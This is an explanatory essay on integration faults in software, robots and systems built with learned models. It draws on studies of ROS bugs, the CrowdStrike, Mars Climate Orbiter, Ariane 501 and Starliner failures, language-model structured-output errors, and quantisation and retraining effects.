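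With version pinning, developers record the exact version of each library, preferably including the libraries' own dependencies, so that every later build uses the same ones. This prevents unexpected version changes, but the pinned versions may still not work together. The list also usually omits the hardware, the operating system and any remote service that another company can update at any time. The project also stops receiving security fixes until somebody changes the list.

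With continuous integration, a server rebuilds the system and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change. If a change breaks the build or a tested connection, the team finds out within minutes or hours and knows where to look. Anderson and colleagues add that developers need fewer stubs, or stand-ins for unfinished parts, because the real parts are being developed at the same time. A passing run shows only that this combination of parts passed these tests in this environment, so it can miss a fault caused by a library that the test server has but the customer's machine lacks.

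The TrainTicket study also illustrates why dependency faults may be under-reported. The 15 students who wrote the tests had to update some of the system's dependencies and remove others before they could run it. They later found no faults in the environment, and Gregor and colleagues suggest this preparation may be why. A missing library often prevents a program from starting at all, so developers fix it before anyone counts faults. Delays are harder to notice, and only the integration tests exposed TrainTicket's unsuitable time limits on waiting for other services.

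### Why form is easier to check than meaning

To check the form of a message, a tool needs only the message and a rule, and both can be stored in the computer. The tool can decide that "5.5" is a number without any information about blood. But a glucose result of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre. To find out which was intended, somebody has to consult the laboratory, its documentation or the patient. Checking meaning requires information about what the message refers to, and this information is often missing from the message. (It becomes scarcer still when one of the parts is a trained model.)

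Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2*, demonstrated the difference between faults that a compiler catches and faults that it misses. They used SysML v2, a language in which engineers describe a system's parts and connections, and which a compiler can check much as it checks a program. They automatically damaged 256 valid models. Twelve kinds of change, such as deleting a bracket or misspelling a connection's endpoint, produced 5,497 models that the compiler rejected. Five other kinds produced 1,402 models that compiled but made no physical sense. About 93% of these connected incompatible ports, such as a mechanical port and an electrical one. In another example, a vehicle part's total mass had the type "force".

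This division is clean partly because Al-Shami and colleagues discarded any syntactic change that compiled and any semantic change that did not. The study therefore cannot show how often engineers make either mistake, or what share of real mistakes a compiler would miss. It does provide 1,402 examples of faulty models that compile. To produce them, the researchers needed a separate set of rules about which ports and units belong together, because the compiler had none.

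Semantic faults are much easier to check for once the rules are written down. The researchers trained two small language models to repair the faults. Before training, the models repaired fewer than 3% of the semantic faults, and adding the relevant rules to the prompt made little difference. After training, with the rules still in the prompt, they repaired 91% to 96%. Their results on syntactic faults were lower, at 58% to 91%, depending on the model and on whether it rewrote the whole file or only suggested a patch. The comparison favours the semantic repairs because the same rules had generated the semantic faults. Nearly all of those faults were also of one kind, whereas engineers' own mistakes are probably more varied.

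The same kind of fault can also be syntactic in one case and semantic in another. Incompatible units appear among both the syntactic and the semantic changes in the study, so the compiler presumably rejects some unit errors and accepts others. A hospital can make part of a semantic problem syntactic by adding a unit field to every result, so that a schema check rejects results without a unit. But the check will still accept a result if the laboratory's program writes "mmol/L" beside a value in milligrams per decilitre.

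Tests that focus on the form of inputs may therefore find few faults in a system whose faults are mostly in its logic. TrainTicket's testers sent its services malformed requests, which requires no knowledge of what a service does. These requests revealed no fault that the other tests missed, while 29 of the 51 faults were revealed only by valid but unusual inputs. However, the final integration suite included no malformed inputs, so the result mainly applies to services tested one at a time.

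### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Falcon runs a program called the sensor on each computer, and frequent content updates define the suspicious behaviour that the sensor looks for. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, the definition of one type of content had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

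The mismatch had been in the sensor since February without doing harm. Earlier updates of this type accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the sensor never read it. When the July update specified a value to look for there, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the update with a validator, but the validator was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

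This is a syntactic fault, since the two sides had different field counts. It fits less well as a dependency fault, although an input was missing, because the sensor had never had a twenty-first value to send. The existing validator missed the fault because it compared the update with the definition, which did not match what the sensor actually supplied. Comparing the two counts would have found it. CrowdStrike later added that check to the sensor's build process, along with a run-time check against reading past the end of the list.

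### Mars Climate Orbiter: pound-force seconds as newton-seconds

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and periodically fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file that the navigators used to estimate the trajectory. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies a unit error in this file as the root cause of the spacecraft's loss. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds.

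One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the file recorded an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, which the navigation software read as 1 newton-second. The software therefore counted only about 22% of each impulse. The error also accumulated faster because the spacecraft's lopsided solar array made thruster firings 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators had expected.

After the last course correction, the navigators expected the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. Over the next week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft needed at least 80 kilometres to survive. After the loss, engineers repeated the calculation with the correct units and got 57 kilometres.

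The fault is semantic, because the numbers had a valid form but the wrong meaning. Syntactic faults helped to conceal it. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation, so they worked from emails about the timing of the firings. Within a week of receiving correctly formatted files in April 1999, they could see that the files underestimated the pushes. NASA considers that the earlier file errors delayed the discovery of the root cause.

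The orbiter is a standard example of an integration fault, but the fault lay in one of its parts, not in how correct parts were combined. The interface control document specified the right unit, and one program violated it. In the terms of Pretschner and Gregor, a team had not built its part correctly, so testing that program against the document could have found the fault before integration. According to NASA, the project had not used the document properly in developing and testing the program, and end-to-end tests did not appear to have taken place.

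The spacecraft also made the same calculation on board in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. NASA thinks that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. In *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a press release from JPL, which managed the mission, the laboratory's director Edward Stone called the mistake a "simple error", but the tracking data alone gave only a weak signal of it. Radio measurements show movement towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line.

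### Ariane 501: old software on a new trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, and especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software converted a quantity related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The processor detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data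 from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The root fault is best described as contextual, because the same conversion had flown on Ariane 4 and became fatal only with Ariane 5's new trajectory. The unrepresentable number itself looks like a syntactic fault, and the AADL Error Library would class it as a detectable value error. A semantic fault followed when the main computer interpreted diagnostic data as flight data.

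The engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to help keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test this reasoning. The calculation aligned the sensors before lift-off and wasn't needed in flight, but it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement for restarting an interrupted countdown quickly.

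Unlike the orbiter's ground software, the inertial reference system met its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against. In full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the two real units with software models. They connected the real unit to the main computer only to test electrical integration and low-level communication, and those tests could not reveal a fault of context. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test using simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation would have exposed the failure.

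### Understanding a fault does not eliminate it

All three accidents involved types of fault that engineers already understood. Programmers had been making mistakes with list lengths for decades before 2024, and a suitable test was possible in each case. People decided that a check was unnecessary, checked against the wrong reference, or did not apply an existing procedure. NASA reports, for example, that the orbiter's team had too little training in recognising which ground software was critical to the mission. Engineers who understand a type of fault know what to look for, but they still have to check every interface where it could occur, and check again whenever either side changes.

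Developers still have to repair the faults that conventional engineering understands. When Gregor and colleagues compared the tested version of TrainTicket with a later release, 33 of the 51 faults remained. Developers had deliberately repaired nine, partly repaired three, and removed six while making other changes. TrainTicket has no real passengers, so its developers had less reason to hurry than a railway would. Still, most of the faults were ordinary programming faults that could be repaired without new research.

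The accidents also show that conventional systems have faults above the level of syntax and dependency. Three famous cases cannot establish how common such faults are, since people remember them partly because they are instructive. But neither the orbiter's navigation file nor Ariane's inertial reference system involved autonomy or a learned component. A semantic or contextual fault in a delivery robot therefore shows that autonomy has created a new kind of fault only if it differs from a confusion of units or the reuse of a part in conditions that its specification left out.

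## Do syntactic and dependency faults look the same in robot and vehicle software?

Even a robot that relies on trained models consists largely of ordinary code. Drivers read the sensors, a planner sends speeds to the wheels, and start-up scripts launch everything in some order. Many robot and driving projects are open source and record their bugs publicly, so researchers can study this code closely. They have mostly looked at packages built on the Robot Operating System (ROS) and at two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo.

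### How ROS joins a robot together

ROS usually runs on Linux and provides messaging, build tools and thousands of reusable packages. A robot's software consists of nodes, separate programs that each do one job. A node publishes messages to a named channel, or topic, and every node subscribed to that topic receives them. The publisher and subscribers have no information about each other. Nodes can also call services, which return an answer, and start actions, which are long tasks such as driving to a point.

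Each topic has a message type that fixes its fields. According to *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), ROS enforces these types at run time, so a mismatch between two nodes may not show when a developer compiles either one. Topic names have less protection because each is just text in the code or in a launch file, the script that starts the nodes, connects them and sets their parameters.

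*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) describes a node that never received the motion data it was waiting for because its developer had confused "imu/data" with "imu_data". Both names are valid, so nothing reported an error. A misspelt parameter can also go unreported, because the node may fall back on a default value. In ROS 1, a node could also start before ROS had stored the parameters it needed.

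### Why some dependency errors appear only at run time

In *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020), Fischer-Nielsen, Fu and colleagues read 224 issue reports from one ROS release and found 78 dependency bugs. The most common kind was a missing build-time dependency (33 cases), which stops the software from compiling or linking. In 23 cases a run-time dependency was missing, so the software could build normally and fail later.

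The second kind arises because a ROS package's dependencies appear in several places. The source code uses a library, the build script finds it for the compiler, and the manifest file lists what the installer must fetch on other machines. Developers tend to write the code first and then forget the manifest, and they don't notice because the library is already on their own computer. On a user's computer, the program typically crashes at start-up, or later if it is written in Python and rarely uses the missing library. ROSCon's *188 bugs later* (2019) gives an example from TurtleBot, a low-cost robot, in which a missing run-time dependency crashed the image-processing node and no camera images arrived.

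A web server can fail in the same way and for the same reason. Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues also wrote three checking programs, none longer than 132 lines, that compare scripts, Python code and launch files with the manifest. They ran the programs on 406 packages and found ten new bugs, three of them very minor. Such checks take little effort, but each covers only one kind of file, and it is hard to predict which ones will find bugs.

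### Are the faults of the same kind?

Timperley and colleagues recreated 221 bugs from seven ROS systems and concluded that ROS developers make similar kinds of mistakes to other developers. They had first tried to sort the bugs into an established catalogue of software weaknesses, but most did not fit. Because the catalogue mainly concerns security, the poor fit is weak evidence that bugs in robot software differ from those in other software.

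Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify faults more finely in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*. They searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, used keywords and manual checks to find 364 interaction faults, and analysed a random third of those faults. The table groups their results. The last column adds the nearest conventional counterpart, which was not part of their study.

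| Fault | Share of 121 faults | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names, or connections set up wrongly | 19% | A client looks for a service at the wrong address |
| Poor synchronisation or scheduling | 19% | Race conditions and deadlocks |
| Messages that break their definition, or that the receiver misreads | 14% | Missing fields and wrong data types |
| Parameters handled wrongly | 6% | Wrong configuration |
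| States handled wrongly | 6% | A request that is invalid in the current state |
| Other faults between software components | 5% | Various, such as memory leaks |
| Hardware | 15% | Device driver and factory machine faults |
| Surroundings, such as collision detection | 17% | Few outside machine control |

The faults in the first six rows, 69% of the total, would be familiar to someone who maintains microservices. For example, one node left a field of a bounding box empty, and another crashed because it compared two timestamps of different types. The faults in the hardware and surroundings rows would be less familiar. In one, a robot arm's gripper swung sideways because the control code ignored that one joint had a different maximum speed from the others. Business software has no comparable faults, but engineers of factory machines do see them, so physical machinery explains the difference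 better than autonomy does. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the search keywords included "topic", "callback" and "hardware", which favoured certain faults.

A different group, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, labelled 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware by what the developers had changed. A fix could have several labels. Path planning accounted for 23% of the labels, data flow for 14%, configuration and environment for 7%, module integration for 6.5%, and dependency updates for just under 4%. Patterns that the group considers independent of driving made up slightly more than half. (The study also has "syntactic" patterns, but these describe which kind of code statement changed, not mismatches of format.)

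The sample includes only fixes that changed a single file, which probably excludes some integration faults, since repairing both sides of an interface usually means editing two files. It may not exclude many, because in the ROS systems that Timperley and colleagues studied, failures typically spread across several components but the fixes were usually a few lines in one file.

### Units and coordinate frames

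Canelas and colleagues also found several kinds of mismatch at the disputed semantic level. One kind is a disagreement about units, as in the Mars Climate Orbiter. For example, one node may publish a rotation rate in radians per second while another reads it as degrees per second, and so underestimates the rate by a factor of about 57.

Coordinate frames cause a related problem. A frame is an origin and a set of axes for measuring positions. A robot has many frames, such as one for each camera and one for its base. ROS keeps them in a tree and converts positions between them. If a developer enters the wrong camera height or forgets a conversion, the resulting positions are wrong even though every number is valid. The delivery robot whose detector measures from the robot's centre and whose planner measures from the front bumper has this fault.

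*PHYSFRAME* (2021) describes a tool that infers which coordinate frame each variable belongs to and reports inconsistent uses, much as a compiler reports a wrong data type. Its evaluation covered 180 ROS projects. The tool depends on written conventions about frames, so it can't help much where developers follow their own unwritten ones. Robot software probably has more opportunities for frame mistakes than most software, but aircraft and industrial arms had coordinate frames long before they had any autonomy.

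### Are the faults as common?

Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues estimated that dependency bugs make up 16% of ROS bug reports and 14% of reports in the 30 most popular GitHub projects. Their method produces part of this similarity, so the figures support equal frequency less strongly than they seem to.

They counted reports containing the letters "depend" and then corrected for errors. In a hand-checked sample of ROS reports, about 54% of the matching reports really described dependency bugs, and so did about 12% of the others. They applied both rates to both populations:

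- ROS: 0.54 × 152 + 0.12 × 1,202 ≈ 226 of 1,354 reports
- GitHub: 0.54 × 1,018 + 0.12 × 18,535 ≈ 2,774 of 19,553 reports

The second term accounts for 64% of the ROS estimate and 80% of the GitHub estimate. It is based on five missed bugs among 43 ROS reports, and the researchers did not measure the rate of missed bugs for the GitHub projects. Before the correction, the letters appeared in 11% of ROS reports and 5% of GitHub reports. Dependency bugs could therefore be about equally common in ROS and the GitHub projects, or perhaps twice as common in ROS.

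Other figures vary even more. Dependency bugs made up 10% of ROS bugs in an early sample from the project behind ROBUST, while Kolak, Timperley and colleagues quote an estimate of 33% in *It Takes a Village to Build a Robot* (2019). Canelas and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Garcia and colleagues in which 27% of driving-system bugs were misconfigurations. In the 2025 study of the same two systems, Apollo and Autoware, only 7% of labels were for configuration, but that study counts kinds of repair, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline. Module integration accounted for 12.4% of the labels in Apollo and 4.6% in Autoware. Those two systems were built for the same job, so a gap between robots and web services would be hard to attribute to autonomy.

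Newer research has done little to answer this question. The 2025 studies have no conventional comparison group, and *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which covers autonomous heavy vehicles, still relies on Garcia's and Timperley's bug studies.

### Are the faults as easy to find?

Many of the old methods still work. Timperley and colleagues judge that existing practices such as type checking and continuous integration could have caught some of the bugs in their collection, but they also found that developers of these systems tested little and mostly by hand. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for driverless shuttle buses that relies partly on message rates, delays and whether each component responds, which operators of web services also track. The monitor also has to account for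 what the vehicle is doing, because a component that matters on the road may be irrelevant while the bus waits at a stop.

Canelas and colleagues identified 50 specific kinds of ROS misconfiguration, but the 18 techniques they reviewed, published between 2018 and 2022, addressed only 23 of them, some only partly. None addressed the categories for timing, launch files, or wrong and missing nodes. The researchers drew the 50 kinds from 228 questions on a help forum, after removing questions about build errors, so their sample favours faults that the ordinary tools had already missed.

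Timing makes tests less reliable. In *Robo-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) collected 236 repair tasks from robotics projects, each with tests that should fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. When they graded 14 tasks at once on a 12-core computer, the developers' fixes failed on 15 of the 103 tasks for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. Eleven of those 15 passed when the computer was less busy, so anyone who ran the tests only on the busy computer would have rejected correct repairs.

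Haratian and colleagues also gave the tasks to AI coding agents. The five main setups solved 40% to 51% of the ROS 2 tasks and 49% to 70% of the tasks from robotics algorithm libraries. This doesn't show that ROS faults are inherently harder to repair, because most of the ROS 2 fixes involved C++, while all the library fixes were in Python. The researchers excluded unstable tests, so the tasks probably underrepresent timing faults.

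Sanghi (2026), in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, describes failures that such tests can miss. Small clock differences, heavy computing load and slight sensor movements may each be tolerable alone, but on a real vehicle they occur together, and the vehicle may brake late without any software failing outright. Sanghi, who develops software for industrial autonomous vehicles, explains how these failures happen but gives no counts of how often they do.

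A fault may also produce no error message. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Apollo bug that kept the car behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. A wrong condition in the code that predicts other vehicles' movements caused the bug. This is a logic fault inside one module, but faults between components are often more obvious. In the ROS study by Chen and colleagues, software crashes were the most common effect, resulting from 27 of the 86 faults with a known impact.

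Lower-level faults in robots are therefore very similar in kind to those in conventional software. Their causes are largely the same too, since many come from teams working independently, unstated assumptions and neglected manifests. The same methods detect many of these faults, though this is harder when timing or hardware matters. Nobody has shown that the faults are equally common in robots and conventional software.

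### Starliner's wrong clock

On 20 December 2019 an Atlas V rocket launched Boeing's Starliner capsule on its first orbital test flight, without a crew. After separating from the rocket, the capsule was supposed to fire its own engines to enter a stable orbit and then travel to the International Space Station. It timed these steps with a mission clock, which it set by reading the time from the rocket. It should have read the time after the final countdown had begun, but it did so too early, so the clock was about 11 hours wrong.

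The automated control system had the wrong time, so it behaved as though the mission had reached a later stage. It missed the planned engine burn and kept firing small thrusters to hold a precise orientation. Ground controllers saw the problem, but an intermittent radio link delayed their commands. By the time they had put the capsule into a stable orbit, it had used too much propellant to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

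Starliner's automation followed rules that programmers had written and used no machine learning, and its fault was ordinary. It is probably best described as a dependency fault, because the capsule needed a time from the rocket and took the wrong one, much as a ROS node can start before its parameters are in place. One could also call it a semantic fault, since the capsule's software misinterpreted a valid value.

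A conventional test could have found it, too. Boeing had ended its joint simulation with the rocket's manufacturer at the point where the capsule separates. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, later said that continuing the simulation to the first engine burn would have exposed the error.

### What changes when nobody is there to notice

Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said on the day of the launch that astronauts on board could have taken over and that the capsule might then have reached the station. Nobody can verify this, and NASA had an interest in reassuring the public, but the reasoning is plausible. An astronaut who had left the launch pad half an hour earlier would know that the mission was not 11 hours old. The control software had no second source to check the time against, so it accepted the wrong value.

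Programmers could have added a check, for example by comparing the clock with the moment when the sensors detected lift-off, but somebody has to think of it in advance and write it down. People compare what a machine is doing with everything else they know, including things that aren't in any specification. When engineers remove the person, they also remove these unwritten checks, and they may not know which ones the system relied on. The same wrong value can then pass directly from one component to the next and on to the engines or wheels.

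How much this matters depends on whether a person would have had the right information, enough time and working controls. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators worked with misleading data for months. On Ariane 501, both inertial units shut down almost at once, too quickly for anyone to respond. Sometimes the fault disables the control a person would use. In a case Chen and colleagues cite, a user pressed "cancel" while a robot was moving. The request crashed the control module, and the robot kept going even after it had hit an obstacle.

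Physical movement increases the harm a fault can do, separately from the loss of the human check. Seven of the 86 ROS faults with a known impact could prevent a robot from ending an action properly, and four produced planned paths straight through obstacles. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs in Autoware and in the driving simulator CARLA and its built-in driving agent, and a check for collisions helped detect 76% of them. That share is high partly because the tool searched for bad driving, and not all the bugs were integration faults. An ordinary car or crane can also hurt people when its software fails, but it usually has an operator who may notice the failure and stop the machine.

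The claim that lower-level faults are equally harmful in autonomous systems is therefore the weakest of the five, even for code with no learned component. Remote supervisors can restore some of the lost protection. NASA concluded that intervention from the ground saved Starliner from destruction. Engineers who rechecked its software during the flight also found and corrected a second serious fault before landing. But remote supervision adds another connection that can fail, and Starliner's radio link was unreliable when the controllers needed it.

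## What changes when the component being integrated is a learned model?

A conventional program that writes messages follows fixed instructions. If it gets the format wrong, it does so whenever the same conditions recur, and a programmer can correct the instructions. A language model, the kind of learned component behind ChatGPT and Claude, builds text from tokens (words or parts of words), usually drawing each one at random from a list of likely continuations. It has no comparable instructions to correct. Engineers now build language models into agents, which are programs that work through a task by sending commands to other software. That software requires each command in an exact format, but the model produces that format only with some probability.

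### Valid messages, most of the time

If each message from a model is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* calls in a task produce valid messages with probability *pⁿ*. For a model that gets the format right 999 times in 1,000, the probability for a 50-call task is 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951, so about one task in twenty contains at least one malformed message.

Actual failure rates can be much higher than one in a thousand. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt, told them to return only JSON, and checked 3,997 attempts. The best model's output was invalid in 3.5% of attempts, and the worst's, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, in 66.1%. Even at the best model's rate, if calls fail independently, only about 17% of 50-call tasks would have no format errors.

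Verma points out that the calls are not independent. In the extreme case, one task in a thousand fails on every call and the rest never fail. Validity per call is still 99.9%, but so is the share of clean tasks, which is much better than 95%. But retrying does not help the tasks that fail. Verma's pipeline returned each validation error to the model and allowed three more attempts, and 948 of 973 runs finished. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs, and in each of those 24 the same field was too long on every attempt.

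The error messages were little help to the model with this. Haiku 4.5 had put its first answers inside a code fence, the backticks that chat programs use to mark code. The validator stopped at the fence and reported only that it could not read the JSON. The excessive length became apparent only after the fence was gone, when the model had already used some of its attempts. Of all the fenced answers in the study, only 48% were valid after Verma removed the fence. Format errors had also hidden a deeper fault in the Mars Climate Orbiter's files, but the engineers could repair the program that wrote them. Developers who use a provider's model can usually only change the prompt and call the model again.

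### What constrained decoding guarantees

Developers can also prevent malformed output instead of catching it. In constrained decoding, software uses the schema to determine which tokens may come next and blocks the model from generating any others. If the schema requires a number after "price", the model cannot begin the value with a quotation mark. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding, but each supports only part of the schema language. No model produced valid output for its 369-field schema for company filings, with or without constrained decoding.

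The guarantee holds on smaller schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without the constraint, the two weakest produced valid output on 11 tasks. With it, all five produced valid output on all 14. The constraint also improved some of the content. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text wrote them as correct numbers once constrained.

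But the constraint could not supply content that the model left out. One task called for two commands, a web search and an email. The smallest model issued only the search, and the schema accepted the one-command list. Another model issued both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen hand-made tasks are too few to show how often this happens. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 21 models. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct. The true gap is probably smaller, because the scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American".

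Constrained decoding can therefore make a language model's output about as reliably well-formed as a conventional program's, at least for moderate schemas. The remaining faults are errors of meaning, which a schema check can't detect.

### Faults that pass every type check

A learned component may also receive the data. Swapped colour channels are the usual example of input that a model accepts but processes incorrectly, and a normalisation mistake has a similar effect. Cameras record the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Developers rescale these numbers before training, and for MobileNet v2, a common image classifier, the new scale runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. If the engineer who installs the model divides by 255 instead, black becomes 0 and white becomes 1. Every value has the right type and lies in the permitted range, but black now has the value that represented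 mid-grey in training.

A conventional parser can raise an error when input breaks its rules. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions that runs on any array of numbers of the right shape, so it returns a score for every category whether or not the image makes sense. One wrong answer does not reveal a fault either, because the model misclassifies some images even when everything is working correctly. The fault appears only as a lower share of correct answers over many labelled images, and nobody labels the images a delivery robot records in the street. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) calls such faults "silent errors".

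An integration fault can lower a learned model's accuracy by too little to stand out from ordinary variation. In tests on mobile devices, *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a different method of resizing images changed classification accuracy by 1% to 3%, and that swapped channels or wrong normalisation lowered an object detection score by up to 4%. If a model is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 new images has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. Engineers can detect smaller losses by running the same images through the old and new installations and comparing the answers for each image, but they need a correct installation to compare with.

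Reduced numerical precision, which Dstl mentions as a difference between training and field hardware, can cause anything from a slight loss of accuracy to an almost total one. To save memory and time, engineers often convert a model's numbers to 8-bit integers, each with a scale factor. If the scale factor is 0.02, the integer 50 stands for 1.0. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran a converted image classifier through a Qualcomm chip's tools, and the tools discarded its scale factors. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without an error. Converting the model with Qualcomm's own tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. The compiler for another company's chip rejected the same class of model, which is much safer than running it with the fault undetected.

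Leaving out a number's scale factor is much like leaving out an impulse's unit, so this is an old kind of semantic fault. On Ariane 501, however, the processor at least detected the number it could not convert. Any accuracy test on the Qualcomm chip would have shown that accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, but a team that tested only on its own computers would have missed it.

Shin also found that two processors using identical scale factors disagreed on 35 to 42 of 1,000 images because they rounded intermediate results differently. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, since each was right about as often as the other on the images where they disagreed. They agreed on every image when running the full 32-bit version. Some vehicles have two different computers check each other, and such a check would report a disagreement on about 4% of images even though neither computer was broken. Shin tested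 only one unit of each device, so the exact figures may not apply to other units.

### Dependencies missing from the manifest

Robot developers sometimes forget to list a library in the manifest. With a learned model, they can also forget things the manifest has no entry for, such as the preprocessing code that crops, resizes and normalises images. Developers often keep this code outside the model file, so engineers have to write it again for the robot. *A Comprehensive Study on Challenges in Deploying Deep Learning Based Software* (2020) reports cases where preprocessing was forgotten or done incorrectly, and suggests building it into the model itself.

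According to *SysNoise* (2023), common image libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster approximation of the decoding formula. A robot that relies on a learned model may therefore need the library its developers used in training, even if another library has the same functions and passes the same tests. Version pinning works as well here as it does for other software, provided someone realises that the library matters.

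A model also depends on its training data, even though the data are not on the robot. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summed up the consequence in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They consider a model with inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*. The weight it learns for each input depends on what the others contribute. If the values of *x₁* change in pattern, say because of a new camera, retraining may alter the weights of all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. A new version of an ordinary library often comes with a list of the functions that changed, but nobody can write such a list for a retrained model.

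When the model runs on a provider's computers, its users may not know which version they have. Only three of Verma's nine models resolved to a dated version. For the other six, the provider returned just the general name, which does not identify a fixed model.

A model can start to behave differently when only the software around it changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another was a compiler fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update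 on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three changes that affected the company's coding agent and two related products. Customers who called the model directly were unaffected.

Microservice developers have similar trouble with updates by cloud providers, so the cause is not new. But a degraded model still returns answers in the right format, and its users may blame their own prompts before suspecting the provider.

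### How a better detector can make a worse robot

A change can do harm even when it is an improvement. Suppose that the delivery robot should keep at least 1 metre away from pedestrians:

1. The old detector has a consistent error and reports everyone as 30 centimetres nearer than they are.
2. The planner's developers start with a limit of 1 metre. In trials the robot actually keeps 1.3 metres away and cannot get through ordinary gaps, so they lower the limit to 70 centimetres. The two errors cancel out, and the robot keeps 1 metre away.
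3. The detector's developers retrain it on better data, and the error disappears. The new detector does better on every test of its own, and the format of its messages is the same as before.
4. The planner still has a limit of 70 centimetres. The robot now passes people at 70 centimetres.

Conventional software has this problem as well. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause, and exposed the compiler fault it had been hiding. But someone can find and read a workaround written in code. The planner's 70 centimetres is also visible, at least to someone who knows why it is there. If the planner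 were a learned model trained on the old detector's output, the correction would be spread over its weights, and no one would have decided to put it there.

Retraining the planner does not always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system in which one model uses a pair of cameras to estimate distances, and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a smaller average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors, but one car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100.

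The average did not show that the new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most cars are. Pedestrian detection suffered for a different reason. Wu and colleagues scored it only within 20 metres, where the new distances were better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model improved the result.

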